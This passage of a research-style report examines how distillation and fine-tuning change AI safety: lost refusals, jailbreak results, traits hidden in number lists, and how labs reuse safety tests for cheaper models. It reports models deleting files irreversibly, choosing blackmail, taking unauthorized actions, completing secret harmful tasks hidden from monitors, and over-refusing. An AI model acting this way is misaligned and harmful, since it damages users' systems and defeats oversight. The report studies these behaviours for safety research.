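| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

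Four of the six students were worse than the aligned model at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, and all six were worse on discrimination. But the average rate of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The students evidently learned some safe behavior from R1's answers, at least by Chinese standards. The 70-billion-parameter student gave half as many harmful answers as Llama 3.3 here, though it did worse than Llama on all of Zhou and colleagues' English tests. So whether distillation made this model less safe depends partly on the test's language and the rules it covers.

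The most dramatic result in this literature also seems to compare a distilled model with the wrong parent. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models and found that R1 distillation cut the adversarial robustness of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. IDA, the distillation method behind the Cogito models, reduced robustness only moderately, and improved it for Qwen2.5 14B. Llama scored 96.6 on safety alignment, which measures how it handles harmful requests. This suggests that the researchers tested the aligned version, whereas DeepSeek had started from the base version.

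The study's adversarial robustness tests slightly reword a sentence and ask the model to classify it, for example as a positive or negative review, so they don't measure refusals either. Deniz and colleagues argue that training on stored teacher text makes the student put nearly all its probability on the teacher's exact words, so small changes in the input cause it to make mistakes. As evidence, they found that the R1 student's internal activations on 50 test prompts were almost unrelated to Llama's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, compared with 0.83 for the IDA student.

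That explanation seems incomplete. Each classification question has only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed would get at least a third right. A score of 2.6 probably means the student often failed to give an answer the scoring software could read. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, since reasoning models can use that many before reaching a conclusion. Another R1 student, based on the newer Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 on the same tests, so R1 distillation doesn't always lead to such a low score.

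The R1 student's other scores are more informative about refusals. It scored 73.4 on safety alignment, compared with Llama's 96.6, and 43.9 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 55.4. These differences are large, but both of the student's scores are still far above zero.

### When the training data include refusals

A developer can avoid missing refusals by having the teacher write some. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested a thorough version of this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They gave the teacher, a reasoning model, a mixture of harmful and harmless requests along with written safety policies, and it wrote its reasoning and then an answer. After filtering out bad examples with Llama Guard, they trained the student on the reasoning and answers without the policies, so that the student would have to learn the rules.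 They combined seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had already had chat training.

The students learned to reason about safety but still gave harmful answers. Larger teachers wrote safer training examples but didn't reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher also damaged general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48 to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A company that uses a very cheap teacher to write its safety data could lose more in quality than it saves in money.

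Many of the failures were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For a significant fraction of the requests that had first produced a harmful answer, more than half of the sampled answers were safe. An evaluator who samples one answer per request can therefore get a different result on the next run.

The researchers also ran each answer through the original student and the distilled one and compared the internal activations, which were more similar for harmful answers than for safe ones. They conclude that the harmful behavior comes from the original student. That is plausible, but the safe answers contain a style of reasoning that the original never used, which would also make their activations less similar.

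Their remedy has the student write eight answers to every request and keeps the one that least resembles the original model. It reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, and still helped after further reinforcement learning. But it also lowered scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. Worse, writing eight answers means that a student that costs a tenth as much as a frontier model would cost about 80% as much, even before the company pays to run the original model for comparison.

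### Repairs and what they cost

Repairing the weights once takes much less compute than checking eight answers to every request. Guo and colleagues tested such a repair on three aligned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first damaged the models deliberately by fine-tuning them on a useful task, such as writing SQL queries, together with 1,500 harmful examples. The damaged models complied with about 62% of harmful requests.

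The repair uses two teachers. On harmful requests, the student learns to match the probabilities of the original aligned model. On ordinary tasks, it learns to match the damaged model, which still has the skill the company paid for. Guo and colleagues call the method on-policy, but their published algorithm scores stored examples and never has the student generate its own text, so it is closer to the 2015 form of distillation.

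The repair used 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful requests and took about 15 minutes. It cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B complied with from 62.1% to 2.4%, while the model's SQL accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. Similar repairs reduced the share to 7.9% for Qwen2.5 and 5.3% for Gemma 2, with almost no change in accuracy. With a smaller set of 512 examples, Llama still complied with 17.6% of harmful requests and lost about six points of accuracy.

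Some older repairs reduced SQL accuracy far more. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals, with extra weight on the first few tokens, lowered harmful answers to 6.3% but also lowered SQL accuracy to 35.8%. Another method, which adds a precomputed "safety vector" to the weights, worked well when the developer happened to use the same prompt format as the harmful data, with 6.3% harmful answers and 60.0% SQL accuracy. With plain text, harmful answers remained at 53.1% and the model lost nearly all of its SQL skill.

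The two-teacher repair also depends on the chat format. When a user removed that format, the repaired Llama complied with 19.7% of harmful requests. The undamaged Llama complied with 18.6% under the same conditions, so the repair had restored the original model's behavior almost exactly, including this weakness. Guo and colleagues instead treat the 19.7% as a rebound.

The damage in this experiment came from harmful data, so the results may not carry over to a student that lost its refusals through distillation on harmless data. Damage from harmless data is usually milder and might be easier to repair. The method also requires an aligned original model. A company that started from a base model would have to use a related aligned model as the teacher, which these experiments didn't test.

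A repaired student can also end up refusing too much, though results from *SafeSteer* (2026), another distillation method, are somewhat reassuring. Its teacher was steered so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned to refuse harmful requests without picking up the teacher's excessive refusal of harmless ones, judging by a search for common refusal phrases in their answers.

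The most obvious fix is to add safety examples to the training data, but the results conflict. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole R1 family on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning, to preserve the models' skill. The rejection rate on risky questions rose by 18 percentage points, harmful answers fell by 1.5 points, and the models showed no significant loss on mathematics, science or coding tests. These results may look better than they should, because the researchers wrote the safety examples themselves and focused on areas their benchmark also covers, such as discrimination.

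In *Imprinting*, a study mainly about traits that pass from teacher to student, Tang and Yen (2026) found that safety fine-tuning made two distilled models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They first distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on correct answers to harmless science questions, after which it complied with 21% of HarmBench requests. Fine-tuning on a public safety dataset raised this to 60% and cut accuracy on unseen questions from 55% to 42%. Compliance also rose in an 8-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM, from 9% to 64.5%.

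Preference optimization on the same safety prompts worked much better. This method trains the model to favor the better of two answers, so it learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Qwen's compliance fell to 7% and Granite's to 0.5%, with accuracy almost unchanged. But Granite became more cautious. In scenarios where the practical choice put only property at risk, it made that choice 69% of the time, down from 86%. A company might not notice this on a question-answering benchmark, but it could matter for an agent that has to complete tasks.

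Good repairs exist and cost very little compared with building the $60,000 ticket sorter. But a company that tests only task performance afterwards could pick a repair that makes the damage worse.

### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments leave out the further alignment training that frontier developers can give a model after distilling it. The closest evidence on those developers' products comes from aiXamine, in which Deniz and colleagues tested the vendors' cheaper models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper labels them "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3", but the full names are in its appendix. The three models scored 95.6, 97.0 and 93.2 on safety alignment, about as high as the best large models in the study.

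A cheap commercial model can therefore refuse reliably. The three models' resistance to jailbreaks varied much more, from 70.3 for Flash to 98.5 for Haiku. Flash is the most relevant of the three because it belongs to a distilled family. The researchers left the vendors' content filters on, so the scores describe the whole service, and the models might do worse without the filters. They also didn't test the larger models of the same generation, so it is impossible to say what, if anything, the cheaper ones had lost.

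Small size doesn't seem to be the main problem. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the overall aiXamine score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but it rose only three more points by 27 billion. Above about 4 billion parameters, training mattered more than size.

The laboratory results apply most directly to companies that fine-tune open-weight models themselves, as Intercom did for its summarizer. Budathoki and colleagues used a similar set-up, but they trained smaller student models on general instructions, using adapters. They expect full fine-tuning to cause similar damage but haven't tested it, and they leave code, mathematics and other specialized data to future work. Harvey's Tenet, a far larger model trained with reinforcement learning, resembles the models in these experiments much less.

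Losing refusals also matters more in some products than in others. Intercom's summarizer passes its text to a search system, so a customer can't easily use it to get instructions for a crime. That would be easier with a legal or medical assistant that answers users directly, or with any model whose weights people can download.

Refusal benchmarks give inconsistent pictures of these risks. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by a Cisco subsidiary in which R1 failed on all 50 harmful prompts, but a later version of R1 scored 97.4 on aiXamine's safety alignment tests. Even within a single jailbreak test, the models tested on aiXamine scored on average 47 points higher in their best category than in their worst, so a company that tests one kind of attack learns little about the others.

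The number of prompts matters too. With 100 prompts, Gemma's rise from 16% to 51% on SORRY-Bench would be obvious, but its rise from 11.6% to 19.6% on HarmBench could easily be mistaken for chance. Reliably detecting a change that small takes about 320 prompts for each version of the model, and a company would have to repeat the test in each prompt format that users can access.

These benchmarks mostly count harmful answers without measuring how useful they are. A 2-billion-parameter model that complies with a request to plan a cyberattack may produce a useless plan, so the small-model experiments could overstate the danger of similar models in use. The same compliance rate would understate the danger of a derivative of a frontier-class open model, which could produce a more useful plan.

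## Laboratory experiments: what else passes from teacher to student

Students can stop refusing requests because their training data contain no refusals, but they can also acquire traits that don't seem to be in the data at all. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the student then said that its favorite animal was an owl too. A company that wants to keep a teacher's bad habits out of its own model would normally delete the examples that show them, but the number lists contained nothing obvious to delete.

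### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) that told it to love a certain animal or person. The teacher continued 30,000 number sequences with up to ten more numbers each. The researchers filtered out every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. They used these to train an adapter for a fresh copy of the same model, which never saw the prompt. As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from a model without the prompt.

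When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Most other effects were weaker, and students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Chess moves transmitted the traits less well than numbers did, and Ministral showed almost no effect.

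Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filter had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell better than chance which ones go with which trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets of numbers, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The information must be in the data, since the student learned from it, but a human reviewer could not find it.

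Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still gave more unethical and dangerous answers.

### Why imitation moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

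student's change = η · JᵀJΔ

To see whether this points toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. The numbers it generates depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 2, which also shifts its numbers by 2. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only on the teacher's numbers. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both of its weights by 0.2, so its preference for owls increases even though the data contains nothing about animals. In a model with different starting weights, the numbers might depend on b − a instead, and the same data would lower a. This is why the effect mostly requires the teacher and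 student to share a starting point.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens in later steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of digits, where guessing would give 10%.

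The student's updates pointed slightly toward digit reading on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075, so the two directions were almost perpendicular, but the small bias added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. However, this repair requires knowing which trait to look for. A published countermeasure instead keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training. It doesn't require knowing the trait, but it lowered accuracy only to 49%.

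### Adapters and matching prompts

In language models the effect is less robust than the theorem might suggest. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt like "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student barely picked up the trait. Some traits have no vector with this effect. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the model's preferences, and its students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

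Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained adapters but not under full fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their tests, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter but only to 10.3% at rank 512. These results are reassuring for companies that retrain all of a model's weights, but less so for those that use adapters, which are the cheapest way to make many specialists.

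Whether the trait appears also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. An evaluator who doesn't use the company's prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

Some specialized models, such as Harvey's Tenet, learn from another model's grades instead of a teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a trait can pass to a student through such grades alone, though the result didn't hold reliably across traits or students.

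### From favorite animals to deleted files

Unsafe behavior can also pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They then had it do safe tasks, such as listing directories, and threw out every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar. The student, a second copy of Llama trained on the remaining records, chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original. In a simulation that carried out the agent's commands, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, up from 6.4%.

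Individual students varied widely around the average. Three that differed only in the random seed chose destruction first between 8.8% and 59.8% of the time, so a company that tests one student learns little about the next one it trains the same way. The filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of 400 records in the three runs, compared with at least 397 for the controls. Removing so many records may have left patterns across the whole set, which Dang and colleagues warn a reviewer who checks records one at a time would miss.

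The number-list mechanism probably doesn't explain all of this. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and the deletion habit also passed between Llama models of different sizes, which can't have the same weights. A teacher's ordinary answers may reveal more about its character than a keyword filter can remove.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update published by Google DeepMind in 2026, reports similar results in larger models. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on written answers.) The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 public prompts. Flash picked up Pro's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026 and its willingness to use blackmail in a contrived test. Training on other models' answers to the same prompts had neither effect. The researchers regard this as evidence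 that subliminal learning was not the cause, because Pro and Flash have different starting weights.

Their most useful finding is that keeping the roleplay prompts but replacing Pro's answers with another model's removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts, about 5% of the total, had almost no effect, even though the blackmail seemed to come from Pro's tendency to roleplay.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reports a similar result with open-weight models from different companies. Conmy trained NVIDIA's Nemotron on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4, which chose blackmail nearly every time.

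| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by a safer model | 8.7% |

The same Gemma data didn't pass blackmail on to a smaller Qwen model, so inheritance across families is far from certain. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of transfer. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on answers to general prompts from a Qwen teacher that repeats Chinese state positions. Only four of the 20,000 prompts and answers touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and he removed those. The student still denied about 35% of documented facts in questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers reduced the denial rate to around 5%.

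For a company that distils from a rented model, this is probably a bigger concern than hidden signals in numbers, because it doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point. The company also has to know about a habit before it can write better answers to correct it.

### One bad task can change the rest

Specialization can cause a related problem even without a teacher. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people and take power. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

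Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code to separate emergent misalignment from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o was affected again, but the only open-weight models consistently affected were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. Small specialists may therefore be at less risk than very large ones, though being small doesn't fully protect a model. In earlier work that the paper cites, bad medical data misaligned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 42% of cases.

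Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of its task. Stopping training before then preserved 93% of task performance on average. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but using a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance. Both remedies need few extra resources, but early stopping requires a company to run a safety test at several points during training.

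Few companies would deliberately train on insecure code. The closest evidence on ordinary data comes from *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research. After a model was fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% that another study had reported for insecure code. But almost a quarter of the model's 1,200 answers were incoherent, so it may have been broadly damaged. *Position* doesn't claim to distinguish such damage from a change of character.

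Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5%. That is more like a loss of refusals than a model volunteering threats. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark, measures the two separately and compares each badly trained model with one trained on matched harmless data. None of these studies used companies' own support tickets or contracts, so they don't establish a rate for ordinary business fine-tuning. The risk from harmless data looks real but low, and it is much less well established than the loss of refusals.

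### Removing a capability through distillation

Developers can also use distillation to keep some of the teacher's knowledge out of the student. Unlearning is training that makes a model fail at a chosen subject, such as making weapons. It usually hides the knowledge without removing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

Two models can pass the same safety test but differ greatly in how easily someone can undo the protection. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean text. They trained it to give almost exactly the same outputs as a model that had only seen English. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the first recovered its Korean much faster than the second learned it.

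A third model, which started from random weights and learned from the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training installs only what the teacher's outputs show, and the Korean knowledge was never in this student's weights. The condition is the reverse of the one for subliminal learning, where the student starts with its teacher's weights. (Cloud worked on both studies.)

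The method also works when the teacher has only imperfectly unlearned a skill. In an arithmetic test, Lee and colleagues trained a model to be maximally uncertain about multiplication and division. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 87% to 1%, while its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. A fresh student distilled from this model was much harder to retrain on multiplication than its teacher was.

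The drawback is cost. Suppressing the skill took ten training steps, but distilling the fresh student took 1,000, as many as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting again:

new weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

They then distilled the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy either recovered at least 95% of the teacher's useful performance or had gone through the original training data once. A higher α destroys more of the hidden skill but makes the repair longer. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. At its strongest, it produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining would take. For a model that costs $10 million to train, that is still $6 million to $8 million, whereas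 the refusal repair described earlier took 15 minutes.

Results were weaker on a more realistic model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma tested on knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The method slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by 4.9%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short distillation run, which used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original training.

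A frontier developer that already plans to train a small model from scratch on a larger one's outputs could add unlearning for little extra money. A company like Intercom doesn't get this benefit, because its summarizer started from Qwen's trained weights. The summarizer keeps whatever knowledge those weights contained, even if the teacher's developer had carefully removed the same knowledge from the teacher.

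### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the value of filtering

Lee and colleagues treat filtering the training data as the ideal, because a model can't have hidden knowledge it never learned. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model behind Harvey's Tenet. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The older Kimi K3 scored 33%. So filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and much of the rest presumably comes from general programming skill.

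Even so, the precaution has one advantage over refusals when a law firm or a bank fine-tunes K3.1 Pro. Training on contracts may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, but it won't teach the model how to attack a network, so the fine-tuned version keeps the gap in its knowledge. Kimi K3 had little protection from refusals to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive cyber operations when British and American government institutes tested it.

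Someone who wants that knowledge back can train the model to regain it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, filtering slowed relearning but didn't prevent it, even though their filter was perfect by design. Kimi K3.1 Pro starts from 81% and already has most of the related skills. Harvey's training run for Tenet cost roughly $1.1 million in GPU time, and a similar budget spent on hacking exercises could probably recover the missing 9.5 points. Most petty criminals couldn't afford that, but a government or a large criminal group could.

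### The student's starting weights

What a derivative inherits, apart from refusals, depends largely on the weights it starts from.

| Student starts from | Traits hidden in unrelated data | Habits in the teacher's ordinary answers | Capabilities suppressed in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own starting weights | Can pass on, mainly through adapters | Often pass on, despite filtering | May remain in the weights |
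| Another trained model | Rarely pass on | Sometimes pass on, despite filtering | Depend on what that model already knew |
| Random weights | Unlikely to pass on | Pass on if the training text shows them | Mostly left behind |

Only the method in the last row comes close to removing a capability permanently, and it is the most expensive way to make a student. Even then, the capability returns if someone retrains the model on the missing subject. A vendor can prevent such retraining by keeping the weights on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

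## Developers' documents: testing small models and watching customized ones

Frontier developers sell cheaper models alongside their flagships. Because a full set of safety tests takes experts, staff time and a lot of computing, they must decide which tests to repeat on the cheaper model and which results to carry over from a stronger one. They report these decisions in system cards or model cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

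### Which tests the labs repeat

Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 four automated tests of whether it could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It skipped the trials with human experts and participants because Haiku is "not at the frontier". It also concluded that Haiku can't dangerously speed up AI research, because the much more capable Opus 5.5 can't. By contrast, METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, tested the September flagships, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their system card.

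OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Astra and, in an appendix, the cheaper Sol and Luna. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Luna scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the High-level biology tests, so OpenAI didn't run the Critical-level ones on it. OpenAI also left Luna out of a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. The only reason OpenAI gives is that earlier cards did the same.

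Google reuses more results from other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) bases its whole assessment of severe risks on tests of a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) takes the same approach, except that Google retested hacking skills because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached its warning level. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a full assessment, which *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on a month later.

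| Model | Severe risks judged from another model | Stated ground | Severe risks tested directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AI research, new biological weapons | Less capable than models below the threshold | Known weapons (automated tests only), covert sabotage |
| GPT-6 Luna | Critical-level biology | Below GPT-5.6 Sol on all High-level tests | High-level biology, hacking, AI research |
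| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | All | No material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro | None reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | All except hacking | No material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None | – | All |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | All | No material gain over Gemini 3.7 Flash | None reported |

The labs ran new tests for ordinary harmful content on all six models. So they usually repeat cheap automated tests and are more willing to carry over results from tests that need human experts.

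A small model's test results often come from a model other than its parent. Google built Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but took the safety result from 3.1 Pro. Anthropic doesn't describe Haiku as a student of Opus, though Haiku's training data included text written by other models. The labs care that the tested model is stronger than the small one, whether or not the two are related.

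Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the company first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, Google looks at the model's provenance, size and benchmark scores, and it may run a lighter set of danger tests. The framework sets no numerical threshold for a "material" increase.

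Under the rule, Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, ten small improvements could each pass as immaterial and add up to a large one.

### When a stronger model's result is enough

The argument for carrying over a result is a chain of two inequalities:

cheaper model's capability ≤ tested model's capability < danger threshold

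If both hold, the cheaper model is below the threshold. Distillation somewhat supports the first, since a student that learns only from a teacher's answers is rarely trained on anything the teacher can't do. Google DeepMind used the simplest form of the argument for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, arguing that Flash was less capable than Pro and that Pro had stayed below every critical level.

By May 2026 that was no longer so clear. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.9% on a test of financial analysis, compared with 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 76.2% against 70.3% on command-line tasks. Pro remained ahead on abstract puzzles and a broad academic exam. Google says none of Flash's gains were material in the areas its framework covers. Improvement in financial analysis doesn't necessarily make a model more useful for building bombs. But command-line skill is useful for hacking, so the extra hacking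 test was a sensible precaution.

Small models can also beat large ones on parts of the tests for dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.534 on predicting how well modified viral shells package their contents, and Astra scored 0.528. Both scores are below OpenAI's Critical threshold of 0.600, and the difference between them is probably noise. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic could discount this result because Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, but Anthropic knew that only because it had tested Haiku directly.

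The first inequality is weakest for a specialist in its own field, because training usually aims to make the model better than its parent there. That is of little concern if Harvey's Tenet is better than Kimi K3 at contracts, but more so for a model trained to find security flaws, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. As of November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index had no separate entry for Flash Cyber. Google may have tested it and published the results elsewhere, or not published them.

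The second inequality can fail too. If the stronger model is over the threshold, its result can't show that the cheaper one is under it. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for hacking and had to show separately that Sol and Luna were below that level. A developer can also skip the argument and apply the same safeguards to both models. Anthropic now treats Haiku 5.5 as able to help with known weapons and puts the same kind of filters on it as on Opus 5. For about a year before that, a model's small size was a reasonable sign that it was harmless. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 came out under a lighter safety level than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, The Decoder reported.

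### Good behavior doesn't carry over

No similar inequality holds for a model's behavior. The table uses results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards, measured without the extra filters the companies add in their products.

| Test | Flagship or larger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hijacks the agent within 15 attempts | Opus 5.5: 1.0% | Haiku 5.5: 7.1% |
| Completes a secret harmful task, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor | Opus 5.5: 49% | Haiku 5.5: 6% |
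| Refuses harmful coding requests | Opus 5.5: 81.0% | Haiku 5.5: 84.3% |
| Resists jailbreaks on the most severe biology requests | Astra: 98.2% | Sol: 81.3%, Luna: 73.0% |
| Resists jailbreaks on hacking | Astra: 91.5% | Sol: 79.8%, Luna: 87.5% |
| Takes an unauthorized action after finding a message board for AI agents | Astra: 0% | Sol: 11%, Luna: 0% |

The cheaper models are safer on some measures and less safe on others, in ways nobody could have predicted from the flagship's scores. Haiku refuses slightly more harmful coding requests than Opus, but attackers can hijack it more easily, mostly when it operates a computer through the screen. Luna resists hacking jailbreaks better than the more capable Sol, although OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general. Of the three GPT-6 models, only Sol took the unauthorized action.

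Anthropic accepts in principle that "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk". For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model didn't advance the company's capability frontier, but its alignment risk, though very low, was higher than that of earlier Sonnets.

Google's September release of Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the value of repeating the behavior tests. The model had no material gain in dangerous capabilities over 3.7 Flash, so the earlier model's severe-risk result carried over. But when Google reran the behavior tests, the rate of policy violations in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points higher. Google called this a slight regression and released the model after a manual review found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

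Small models still get less attention in some respects. For the previous generation, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to forecast how often it would break the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a forecast for the flagship, Sol, but not for the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI also protected Sol and Terra, but apparently not Luna, with classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can stop an answer midway. It is easier to defend not testing how well Luna can control its reasoning. In one comparison, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time and Sol only 23.2%, and Luna would probably have done worse than Sol.

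It would be sensible to carry over capability results after a quick check, but always to repeat the tests of refusals, honesty and resistance to attack. The labs mostly do this with their own models, and a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has at least as much reason to do it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal exemption. Its safety chapter gives developers one way to meet the EU's duties for models with "systemic risk". The chapter's chairs say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that these are the most advanced models on the market, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 4 Opus when the Code came out.

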